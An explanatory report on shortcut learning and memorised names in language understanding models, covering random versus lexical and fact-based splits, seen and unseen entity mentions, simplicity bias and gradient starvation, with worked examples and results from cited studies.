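# Shortcut learning and memorised names in language understanding models

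## What does it mean for a language model to take a shortcut or memorise a name?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model scores well on a test by following a rule that has little to do with the task the test was meant to measure. In language processing, the rule can be as simple as "if the sentence contains *not*, answer *contradiction*". It can also rely on memorised names. A program that labels *Baghdad* as a place because its training examples did will keep labelling it correctly whatever the surrounding words, and the usual tests will give it full marks.

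### Training sets, test sets and the random split

Most of these models learn from labelled examples, which are texts paired with the answers people want. Developers divide the examples into a training set, which the model learns from by adjusting its internal numbers, and a test set, whose answers they hold back. After training, they run the model on the test set. Most benchmarks (shared datasets on which research groups compare scores) use a random split, which assigns examples to the two sets by chance, often in a proportion of 80 to 20.

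A program could get everything right on its training set by storing each example in a table, so a high training score is little evidence of learning. The table has no entry for a new example, so a program that still answers correctly must have picked up some regularity that extends beyond its training examples. Splitting the data at random also gives the training and test sets the same distribution, P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the answer. The test score is therefore a fair estimate of how the model will do on more data of the same kind. Concluding that the model has learned the task requires the further assumption that any regularity that works on this data is the one the designers had in mind.

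Language models usually train in two stages, as Du, He and colleagues (2022) describe in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*. In pretraining, the model learns from a large body of general text, for example by guessing words that the developers have masked. In fine-tuning, it then learns from labelled examples of one task. A benchmark's training set normally belongs to fine-tuning, so a name missing from it may still have appeared in the pretraining text. Very large models can also skip fine-tuning and work from a prompt that contains instructions and perhaps a few solved examples.

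### What counts as a shortcut

The standard definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a rule for turning inputs into answers that fits the training examples and passes a test on a random split, but is not the rule the designers intended. Shortcuts break down on data that differ systematically from the training data. Most possible rules are useless, and some fit the training examples but fail the random-split test. The intended rule also passes that test, if the model can express it.

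In a toy experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with that layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned the positions. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the right feature to use.

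A rule is therefore a shortcut only relative to the solution somebody intended, and Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder. For language tasks, it helps to add the condition that the task stays the same while the data change. If a model trained on English news fails on English news about different people, it has probably taken a shortcut, but failing on Finnish poetry would not show that it had.

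A random split can't expose any of this, because the shortcut is present in both the training and test data. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) makes this point about the 80/20 split in its study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, where text length gave away the label. Newer training methods haven't removed the problem either. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on stories that test whether a reader can follow what the characters believe. The stories allowed shortcuts, and the models' scores on that dataset rose, but their written reasoning was rated lower than the reasoning produced by step-by-step prompting without this training.

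### Five tasks and one score

Most of the evidence on shortcuts and names comes from five tasks.

Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and giving each a type. In *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a named entity as roughly anything that a proper name can refer to, such as a person, a place or an organisation. A standard example is "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", which contains an organisation, a person and a location. It comes from *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, which introduced one of the field's main benchmarks. The words in a text that refer to an entity are called a mention of it. The same string can name different entities, and only the context shows which one is meant. For example, *Washington* is a person in a sentence about someone's birth, a team in a sentence about a four-game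 series and a place in a sentence about a state visit.

Coreference resolution means deciding which mentions refer to the same entity. In "Victoria Chen saw her pay jump", a system should link *her* to *Victoria Chen*, and also *the 38-year-old* if that phrase comes later. Jurafsky and Martin's *Coreference Resolution and Entity Linking* (2026) opens with a longer version of this example.

Relation extraction is the task of identifying how two entities are connected according to the text. The output is a triple of head, predicate and tail. A system given "American Airlines, a unit of AMR Corp." should produce something like (American Airlines, part of, AMR Corp.).

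Question answering takes several forms. In reading comprehension, the model gets a question and a passage. In open-domain question answering, it gets only the question, such as "where are the cones in the eye located", and must return *retina*, either by searching a collection of documents or by using information stored in its parameters during training.

In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), might be true (neutral) or is definitely false (contradiction). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reprints an example from the instructions to the people who wrote one such dataset. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" is an entailment,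 "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction.

For inference, plain accuracy will do as a score, since every pair gets exactly one of three labels. Name recognition and relation extraction need something else, because a system can miss things that are there and also report things that aren't. Precision is the share of the system's predictions that are right. Recall is the share of the right answers that the system found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

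F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text contains 80 names, and a system marks 50 phrases as names and gets 40 of them right. Precision is 40/50, or 0.80, recall is 40/80, or 0.50, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 0.62. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower number, so a system can't get a good F1 by marking everything or by marking only the safest cases. IEEE's *Named entity recognition* explains that a name normally counts as correct only if both its boundaries and its type are correct.

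### Three things a model can remember

The simplest thing for a model to memorise is that a word tends to occur with a particular label. Gururangan and colleagues found that *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* in a hypothesis strongly indicate contradiction. So does *sleeping*, because being asleep is incompatible with nearly any activity in the premise. A model that has learned these associations can often answer without comparing the two sentences. Eight years later, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists *not*, *nobody*, *no* and *never* as the top signs of contradiction for a model that saw only hypotheses. The similar result is unsurprising because researchers still use the same dataset.

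Entity memorisation works the same way, with a name in place of the word. The model predicts a label from a name because that name had that label in training. In *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017) built a program that only memorises. It gives each string the label that string had most often in the training data, and where two stored names overlap, as *New York* and *New York City* do, it takes the longer one. It ignores context, so it makes mistakes on names with more than one use. Trained neural models make mistakes on these names too. *Padārtha* (2026), a name-recognition benchmark for classical Sanskrit, contains 1,227 test mentions in which a name has a type other than its most common one. Fine-tuned models gave 27 to 33 per cent of these a wrong label, and gave the right label no more often than a wrong one.

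A model can also remember a whole example together with its answer. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found the question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" in a test set and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" in the matching training set. The answer to both is Jason Marsden. The makers of these datasets had split them at random and no question occurred twice in exactly the same words, but some test questions were paraphrases of training questions. Most of the pairs Lewis and colleagues checked differed by only a word or two.

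Relying on memorised facts is not obviously a fault. Baghdad *is* a place, and human readers use that knowledge too. Lewis and colleagues count recalling the answer to a question met in training as the most basic thing a question-answering system should manage. But a score earned this way can be mistaken for evidence of understanding. Geirhos and colleagues compare the situation to an exam in which Bob, who learned the chapter by rote the night before, outscores Alice, who understands the subject. Bob's facts are correct, but anyone who concludes from his grade that he understands Roman history is mistaken. The word *nobody* is a worse case than Baghdad, since its link with contradiction reflects only how people wrote one dataset.

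### Why this differs from reciting text

In public debate about large language models, "memorisation" usually means that a model reproduces a passage of its training text word for word. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) calls this verbatim memorisation. It matters a great deal for privacy and copyright, but it is different from memorising a name. A name recogniser that has tied *Baghdad* to *location* outputs only labels, so a search for copied passages would not detect this.

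*FictionalQA* (2025) distinguishes verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, where the model reproduces the content in different words, and stylistic memorisation, where it reproduces only the form. The paper reports that models very often learn the facts in a document without being able to reproduce any of its text. Entity memorisation is closest to the factual kind, but the model has to retain only a link between a string and a label. Memorising a question with its answer is closer to verbatim memorisation, but even then the model only has to recognise the question when someone rephrases it.

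### Seen and unseen names

To find out how much of a score depends on memory, researchers sort the test items into seen and unseen. A name, word or answer is seen if it also occurs in the training set. Overlap is the share of test items that are seen.

Studies differ slightly in how they separate seen mentions from unseen ones. Augenstein and colleagues go by the written form alone. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, require the same form, capitals included, with the same type, and they add a middle group for mentions that share at least one significant word with a training mention of that type. In an example from *TMR* (2021), a proposal for scoring difficult names separately, *Newcastle* appears only as a location in the training data but as an organisation in the test data. The test mention counts as seen if only the form has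 to match, but as unseen if the type must match too. Unseen seems the better description, because a memorised label would produce the wrong answer. *Separating Retention from Extraction in the Evaluation of End-to-end Relation Extraction* (2021) applies the same idea to relations, comparing the whole triple.

Pretraining makes the distinction even less clear. In *A Human Subject Study of Named Entity Recognition* (2023), on music requests, training and test sets shared at most 15 per cent of their entities, but the language model BERT had been exposed to up to half of the entities during pretraining. It found far more of the familiar names than the unfamiliar ones, but still did quite well on the unfamiliar ones, so it was evidently using context too. However, exposure to a name in running text is different from exposure to it with a label. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*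 (2026) tested whether eight large language models had memorised name-label pairs during pretraining. Given only five solved examples, the models scored far below their fine-tuned versions. The gap shouldn't have been so large if they had already memorised the pairs. The researchers conclude that the models don't rely on memorised labels. That seems a reasonable inference about pretraining, but the comparison is weaker evidence about labels learned during fine-tuning.

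Sorting mentions into seen and unseen reveals differences between models that an overall score can hide. Suppose a test has 100 mentions, 70 of them seen. Model A finds and labels 98 per cent of the seen mentions correctly and 30 per cent of the unseen ones, while model B manages 80 and 72 per cent. They would tie on a leaderboard, because A gets 68.6 + 9 = 77.6 mentions right on average and B gets 56 + 21.6 = 77.6. At the same rates, on text where only 20 per cent of the mentions are seen, A would get 43.6 out of 100 right on average and B would get 73.6.

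| | Seen names right | Unseen names right | Score with 70% seen | Score with 20% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 30% | 77.6% | 43.6% |
| Model B | 80% | 72% | 77.6% | 73.6% |

If *s* is the share of seen names, A scores 0.98*s* + 0.30(1 − *s*) and B scores 0.80*s* + 0.72(1 − *s*). The two scores are equal at *s* = 0.7. A would rank first on a benchmark with a larger share of seen names, even though B is the better model for almost any practical purpose.

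The figures are invented, but the overlap is plausible. Taillé and colleagues counted how many test mentions occur in the training set with the same form and type, and found 52 per cent in CoNLL-2003 and 67 per cent in OntoNotes, the two main English benchmarks. They consider this much overlap unrealistic, because a system in use has to process orders of magnitude more documents than were labelled to train it. With CoNLL-2003's news articles as the training set and OntoNotes as the test set, overlap fell to 42 per cent. With a collection of social media posts as the test set, it was 7 per cent, which is probably near the low end, because the collection was chosen for its new and unusual names. At 7 per cent overlap, Model A would score about 35 and Model B about 73.

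Even that may overstate how well A does, because the calculation assumes each model's success rates stay the same when the text changes. In experiments by Taillé and colleagues, the gap between seen and new names widened on unfamiliar kinds of text. Overlap also shrinks over time. Augenstein and colleagues note that the places in English newswire were often Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, but more often Atlanta, Bosnia and Kabul in 1996. A model that depends on the names in its training set would become less accurate over those years even on the same kind of text.

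## Why does training favour frequent cues and familiar names?

Training can teach a model to associate *nobody* or *Baghdad* with a label only if the two are correlated in the data, so the explanation starts with how people make datasets.

### Habits that make single words predictive

Some of these patterns come from the people who write the examples. Workers who have to write many contradictions soon learn to add *not* because it is quick, and shared instructions can lead them to use the same phrases. Other patterns come from the source texts. A year of newswire repeatedly names the places that were in the news that year, and film reviewers mostly use *amazing* for films they liked.

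Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in a task meant to test language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Competent readers know that *amazing* can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so they judge a review by how its words combine. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature alone carries any information about the label. With two balanced labels, this means p(y | x) = 0.5 for every word x.

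A simple statistic measures how far a dataset departs from that ideal:

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

Here n is the number of times a word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p0 is the share expected if the word carried no information about the label. The denominator is the typical distance between p̂ and p0 that chance would produce. If a word occurs in 400 examples, and 60 per cent of them have one of two balanced labels, the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025 and z = (0.60 − 0.50)/0.025 = 4. Chance would produce a value that high about three times in 100,000.

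That looks conclusive for one word, but a dataset has thousands, and a few will score high by luck. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a large inference dataset, so they raised the threshold to about z = 5. The word in the example would fall short, but with the same 60 per cent in 800 examples, it would reach z = 5.7 and pass. A word that occurs 40,000 times needs only a little over 51 per cent. The test therefore picks out common words that occur slightly more often with one label, which earlier studies had missed because they ranked words by the size of the imbalance. In SNLI, *for* and *to* occur more often with the neutral label, and *there* and *near* with entailment.

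Models learn these slight leanings. Gardner and colleagues fed single words to a model fine-tuned on SNLI, leaving the rest of the input empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the model's probability for their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the effect in full sentences may differ.

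Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. Suppose annotators discard a fraction *r* of the examples in which a word appears with the "wrong" one of two labels. The share with the other label is then 1/(2 − *r*), so discarding a third of them produces the 60 per cent in the example. The share stays at 60 per cent however many examples the same people write, while z grows with the square root of n.

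The assumption that no single word should be informative is too strict for some tasks. Gardner and colleagues themselves make an exception for grammar. A phrase that begins with *of* almost never attaches to the verb *have*, so a model that has learned this has learned something about English. The link between *Baghdad* and *location* is similar. A high z shows that a word is associated with a label, but people still have to decide whether a model should be allowed to use that association.

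### What a 95 per cent cue leaves to learn

A small logistic model shows what happens once such a cue is in the data. In this example, there are two equally common labels and one cue, which points to the correct label in 95 per cent of the training examples. The model has a single weight *w* and assigns a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)) to the label the cue points to. Training changes the weight in proportion to each example's residual, which is 1 minus the probability assigned to the correct label. The weight starts at 0, so every probability and residual is initially 0.5.

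Raising *w* improves the predictions for the 95 per cent of examples that follow the cue and worsens them for the 5 per cent that are exceptions. The two effects balance when the predicted probability reaches 0.95, at *w* ≈ 2.9. The residual is then 0.05 for an example that follows the cue and 0.95 for an exception.

Now add a second feature that stands for the intended rule and is right every time. The pull on its weight is the average residual over all the examples:

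| | Share of examples | Residual at the start | Residual once the cue is learned | Pull towards the intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming examples | 95% | 0.5 | 0.05 | falls from 0.475 to 0.0475 |
| Exceptions | 5% | 0.5 | 0.95 | rises from 0.025 to 0.0475 |
| All examples | 100% | 0.5 | 0.095 | falls from 0.5 to 0.095 |

Learning the cue has removed four fifths of the pull. Half of what remains comes from the exceptions, which a large network can memorise. In a training set of 10,000 examples there are only 500 exceptions, and the network can identify each by a rare word or name in it. It would then get everything right in training, about 95 per cent right on a random split, and 50 per cent right on data where the cue no longer predicts the label.

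However, this example does not fully explain why a model would favour the cue. If the intended rule were available as a ready-made input, this model would eventually learn it, because 0.095 is still more than zero. The initial pull towards the rule is even slightly stronger than the pull towards the cue (0.5 against 0.45). The model would favour the cue only if the cue were easier to learn.

### Easy rules first

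Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network step by step to reduce its error, tends to find simple rules before complex ones. Many researchers cite this tendency, called simplicity bias, as a reason why networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that the bias can be extreme. They counted a feature as simpler if separating the labels with it took a boundary with fewer straight pieces. In one of their datasets, each image was a handwritten digit stacked with a photograph, and zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks. With only the photographs to go on, one network could tell them apart 95.4 per cent of the time. But networks trained on the full images ignored the photographs, and shuffling the photographs made almost no difference to the outputs.

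Another of their experiments resembles the logistic example. A simple feature predicted the correct label 95 per cent of the time, and several more complex features always did. The networks scored between 98 and 99.9 per cent on the training data and about 95 per cent on the test data. This gap suggests that they had memorised many of the training examples where the simple feature was wrong. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature, the networks' score fell to 50 per cent. When the researchers removed it, the same kinds of network learned the complex features and scored 100 per cent, so neither the amount of data nor the size of the network had prevented them from learning those features before.

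These datasets are artificial because the field had no general definition of a feature that would apply to natural data, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They provide such a definition, but only for networks with a single hidden layer.

The shrinking pull in the table is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Pezeshki and colleagues define it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i* in the training data and *z*ⱼ the trained model's response to feature *j*. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if d*z*ⱼ/d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0, meaning that strengthening *i* reduces the model's response to *j*. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two labels and two features that occur in the same examples but differ in strength.

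They also tested it on coloured digits, where the task was to tell 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75 per cent accuracy. Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90 per cent of the training images but only 10 per cent of the test images. Ordinary training gave 91.1 per cent accuracy on the training images and 23.7 per cent on the test images. The researchers then added a penalty on large outputs, which keeps the model from becoming so confident from colour alone that it stops learning. Test accuracy rose to 68.4 per cent, compared with 73.0 per cent for a network trained on grey images. They used the test images to help choose the settings, so this figure overstates the benefit. The result still shows that the training images contained enough information about shape. When given coloured images without a digit, the network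 trained with the penalty still followed the colour.

A familiar name can have the same effect as the colour. Once a name recogniser labels *Baghdad* as a location with near certainty, every further sentence about Baghdad has a tiny residual, so the model learns little from it about phrases such as *heads for*. Recognisers do learn less from context when names are repeated frequently.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs match. Neither input alone is informative, so this is about the smallest possible competency problem. A third input, the cue, nearly always agrees with the label. The paper proves that gradient descent learns the cue first and exponentially fast, and that a stronger cue holds back the matching rule more. If exceptions become rare enough as the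 number of inputs grows, the network ends up right on almost every example where the cue agrees with the label and wrong on almost every exception. This happens even with enough data to learn the matching rule if there were no cue. If exceptions remain a fixed share of the data, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the rule, though it never forgets the cue.

Simplicity bias does no harm when the intended rule is the simple one. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small language models on chains of arithmetic such as 2 × 9 − 19 = 18 − 19 = −1, with errors in some of the steps. Getting the answer from the middle step, 18 − 19, takes one operation instead of the two needed from the original expression. The models used the middle step until errors passed a threshold, and then began to skip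 it.

Earlier training also affects which features are easy to learn. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), an image model learned to tell dogs from cats in pictures where the animals' colour correlated with the label. It relied on colour without pretraining, but relied more on the animal itself after pretraining on a collection that included dogs and cats.

### Frequent words and frequent names

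Cues also differ in how often they occur. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, ranked the words of a training set for each label by local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

The first factor is how often word w occurs with label y, and the second grows with how much the word raises the chance of that label. A rare word scores low even if it predicts the label perfectly. The result is a long-tailed distribution, with mostly function words, negations, numbers and punctuation in the head and the words with the most content in the tail.

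The researchers then estimated how much each word contributed to BERT's predictions. On MNLI, another large inference dataset, the most important word was in the top 5 per cent of the ranking in 25.3 per cent of the training examples, and at least one of the three most important words was in 66.0 per cent. On FEVER, which tests checking claims against evidence, the shares were 10.8 and 31.4 per cent. These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the most common words also make up a large part of any sentence and would often be rated most important by chance.

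An experiment with a planted cue is more convincing. The researchers put an unusual quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in a tenth of the entailment examples and trained a smaller version of BERT on the altered data. When they added the mark to every pair in a difficult test set, the model answered *entailment* every time.

Du and colleagues give each training example a shortcut degree, a score that combines two signs of shortcut use. The first is 1 if either of the two most important words is in the head of the distribution, and 0 otherwise. The second is based on the idea that models learn shortcuts early and then keep using them. It compares the model after its first pass through the data with the finished model, and equals the similarity of their word importances if both give the same answer, and 0 otherwise. Adding the two values and rescaling gives a degree *b* between 0 and 1.

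Their training method, LTGR, uses this score to make a model less confident on suspect examples. It first trains a teacher model in the usual way, then raises the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − *b* and rescales them to sum to 1. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 stay the same when *b* = 0, become 0.68, 0.16 and 0.16 when *b* = 0.5, and become equal when *b* = 1. A student model of the same design then learns from a mixture of these softened probabilities and the true labels.

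| BERT's accuracy (%) | Usual training | LTGR | LTGR with shuffled shortcut degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary test | 84.20 | 84.39 | 84.18 |
| MNLI, hard subset | 75.38 | 77.12 | 73.66 |
| HANS | 52.17 | 58.03 | 55.28 |

HANS is a set of artificial sentence pairs in which the amount of shared wording is a misleading cue, and guessing scores 50 per cent. LTGR's gains came with no loss on the ordinary test, where three rival methods lost between 0.7 and 3.2 points. As a check, the last column shows the results when the researchers shuffled the shortcut degrees, assigning them to the wrong examples. More than half of the gain on HANS remains, so much of it comes from making the model less confident in general. On the hard subset, the shuffled version does worse than usual training, so there the shortcut degrees do seem to identify the right examples.

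All this concerns fine-tuning, but frequent names also have an early advantage in pretraining. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models throughout pretraining with questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. France is much smaller, but the training text mentions it about three times as often. At each stage, the researchers checked whether a name's frequency, its position in the question or the true answer best predicted the model's choice.

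The researchers trained small models of 163 million parameters on ordinary text mixed with varying amounts of solved comparisons. In every mixture, the models first chose the more frequent name, a preference that peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. When solved comparisons made up 0.01 per cent of the data or less, the models then favoured whichever name stood in a particular position, and never learned the task. With 0.1 per cent, they also went through this position phase but then learned to compare, and with 1 per cent they went directly from choosing the more frequent name to choosing the correct one. When the researchers evened out how often each country appeared, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner.

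The phases came in the same order in OLMo-2, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The versions with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got past relying on position, while those with 13 and 32 billion learned to compare countries' areas. In the earliest available version of the largest model, name frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 variants of the task. These included 8 of the 9 variants that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model can't simply have been showing partial knowledge of the answers. Chan and colleagues could alter the training data only for the small models, and evening out how often names appeared also changed the topics of the text. The evidence that frequency causes the first phase is therefore good for small models and indirect for large ones. Even late in training, the small models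 were more accurate when the correct answer was the more frequent name.

Frequency only partly determines what a model learns about an entity. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts in a 1-billion-parameter model and found that it recalled frequent ones better overall, but forgot some that had appeared more than a thousand times and learned some that had appeared ten times or fewer. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued the pretraining of existing models on new documents and found that entity frequency was the best predictor of whether a model picked up the new information. Even for frequent entities, the models often lost it again.

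### When memorising rare examples pays

Most names are rare. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, in which the *k*th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/*k*, so a few words are very common and most hardly ever occur. Plain gradient descent learns the rare ones slowly. Developers normally train language models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, and *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) found that Adam works much better on rare words. Practical training methods can therefore learn rare items, but this doesn't explain why storing them should improve a model's score.

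In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) treats a dataset as a mixture of many small groups, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle, whose frequencies have a long tail. A training set of *n* examples will contain many groups only once. Some of these single examples come from groups with a frequency of around 1/*n*, which are likely to turn up again, so storing the label improves accuracy on the whole group. Others come from much rarer groups that will probably never recur, so storing their labels barely improves accuracy. No learning method can tell from a single example which kind it has, so it must store both to benefit from the first.

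Failing to memorise rare examples can raise a model's error substantially. In Feldman's numerical example there are 50,000 possible items with Zipf frequencies and *n* = 50,000 training examples. About 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each one that the model fails to fit adds about 0.47/*n* to its expected error. With ten balanced labels, a method that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible rate of about 15 per cent. But memorising is unnecessary if the model can predict the label from other examples, and it can do harm if an example is wrongly labelled in a group with many correct labels.

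Feldman defines the memorisation of a label as the probability that the model gets an example right after training on the full set, minus the probability that it does so after training without that example. Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained thousands of networks on random 70 per cent samples of image datasets, and compared networks trained with a given picture to networks trained without it. On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training pictures had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points.

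They also looked for pairs in which one memorised training picture strongly affected one test picture. On CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, they found 1,015 such pairs. Removing the training pictures in those pairs lowered accuracy on the affected test pictures from 72.1 to 45.4 per cent, which accounted for nearly all of the drop in accuracy across the whole test set. The strongest effects almost always came from near-duplicates, an accident of how people collected the data, like the paraphrased questions about *A Goofy Movie*. More than 80 per cent of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

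The experiments used only images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory on language tasks. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets. Still, the theory and the image experiments suggest that memorisation is not a fault in itself. Feldman and Zhang warn that methods which limit it will reduce accuracy most for groups with few examples.

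However, Feldman's result is about accuracy on more data from the same source, which is what a random split measures. Storing the label of a surname seen once helps a recogniser if that surname reappears with the same type, but not on a text full of new people. His definition also misses much of what this report calls entity memorisation. If *Baghdad* occurs in 500 training sentences, always as a location, removing one sentence changes nothing, so that sentence's memorisation score is close to zero. The model may still be ignoring the context in all 500. To check, researchers would have to remove every sentence that contains the name, or test the model on names that weren't in its training data.

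## How can a controlled split tell memory from the task?

One way to test for memorisation is to ensure that no word in the test set appeared with a label in training. Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015) did this in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, for classifiers that decide whether one thing is a kind of another, as a dog is a kind of animal. They found that the classifiers had mostly learned which words are typical categories, which researchers call lexical memorisation. After training on (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (horse, animal), such a classifier can answer yes whenever the second word is *animal*, so it would also accept (banana, animal).

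### Splits with no shared words

A random split leaves *animal* in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by using this rule. The lexical split prevents this by randomly assigning words, rather than pairs, to the training or test side and keeping only pairs whose words are both on the same side.

The price is data. If a share *p* of the words goes to training, and the two words of each pair are assigned independently, the pairs divide as follows:

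training = *p*², test = (1 − *p*)², discarded = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.8, 64 per cent of the pairs stay in training, 4 per cent form the test set and 32 per cent are discarded. From 10,000 pairs, a random 80/20 split gives 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, while the lexical split gives 6,400 and 400. Dividing the words equally makes the test set larger but discards half the pairs. A model may therefore score lower on a lexical split because it can no longer use memorised words or because it has learned from fewer examples.

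Shwartz and Waterson (2018), in *Olive Oil is Made of Olives, Baby Oil is Made for Babies*, ran an experiment that helps to separate memory from the task. Models had to choose which of 37 relations holds between the words of a noun compound. A model can do well by remembering that compounds ending in *guide*, such as *travel guide* and *fishing guide*, have the label *topic*. Besides a random split and a full lexical split, the researchers made two one-sided splits, one in which only the first word had to be new and one in which only the second did. A one-sided split discards no compounds, because it assigns each compound by one word alone.

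They compared several models. A lookup baseline gives each compound the relation that its first or second word most often has in the training data, using whichever word works better, and guesses if that word is new. A word-based model, from earlier work by Corina Dima, combines numerical representations of the two words. A phrase-based model uses only phrases, such as *made of*, that link the two words in a large body of text. A combined model uses both the word representations and the phrases.

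| Split | Training compounds | Lookup (F1) | Word-based (F1) | Phrase-based (F1) | Combined (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14,369 | 0.319 | 0.725 | 0.538 | 0.714 |
| New first words | 9,783 | 0.292 | 0.607 | 0.472 | 0.613 |
| New second words | 9,185 | 0.222 | 0.450 | 0.448 | 0.510 |
| All words new | 4,730 | 0.066 | 0.334 | 0.423 | 0.421 |

The word-based model scored highest on the random split but lowest of the three trained models when all the words were new. Its score fell by more than half, while the phrase-based model's fell by about a fifth with the same reduction in training data. Lack of data is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, though some models do need more examples than others. The one-sided splits are better evidence because their training sets are nearly the same size. The word-based model's score fell 27 points with new second words and only 12 with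 new first words, so it relied mainly on the second word.

The full lexical split kept only 7,213 of the 19,158 compounds, or 38 per cent, because it also had to include a third set for tuning the models. Its test set had 869 compounds, too few for a difference of one or two points between models to mean much.

Researchers also have to decide which part of an expression must be new in the test set. In *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things*, Klubička, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2023) tested whether a classifier can tell idiomatic uses of phrases such as *blow the whistle* from literal ones. They had 1,205 sentences containing 28 expressions, and trained on the 21 whose verbs occur in several idioms. They tested on the seven whose verbs occur in only one, such as *hold fire*, so both the expression and its verb were new to the classifier. For comparison, they repeatedly drew seven test expressions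 at random, which allowed the same verb to appear in training and testing.

The score was the chance that the classifier ranks a random idiomatic sentence above a random literal one. With sentence representations from BERT, it was 0.841 on the stricter split and 0.852 on the random draws. With an older method that gives each word one fixed representation, it was 0.749 and 0.772. New verbs made the task only slightly harder, and even that is uncertain, because seven particular idioms could be harder for other reasons.

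### Splits with no shared facts or names

When the output is a sentence, it is impractical to stop the training and test sets from sharing individual words, but researchers can stop them from sharing facts. Aharoni and Goldberg (2018), in *Split and Rephrase*, studied the task of breaking a long sentence into several short ones with the same meaning. The benchmark had more than a million examples, but only about 5,500 distinct long sentences and 9,552 distinct short ones. Of the distinct short sentences in the test set, 89.8 per cent also occurred in the training set.

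Their first model scored 77.5 on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences an output shares with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best earlier text-only model had scored 48.9. But when they checked 1,693 sentences that a model had produced, 1,645 (97.16 per cent) appeared word for word in the training set. They then gave the model an input consisting only of the name *Alan Shepard* repeated three times. It generated text saying that Shepard was dead and had been a test pilot, which is true but was not in the input.

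The dataset's makers had recorded the facts behind each sentence as triples, such as a person, *born in* and a city. Aharoni and Goldberg used these to build a new split. They divided the long sentences at random, subject to two conditions:

1. Every type of relation, such as *born in*, must occur in the training set.
2. Every complete fact must occur in only one of the sets.

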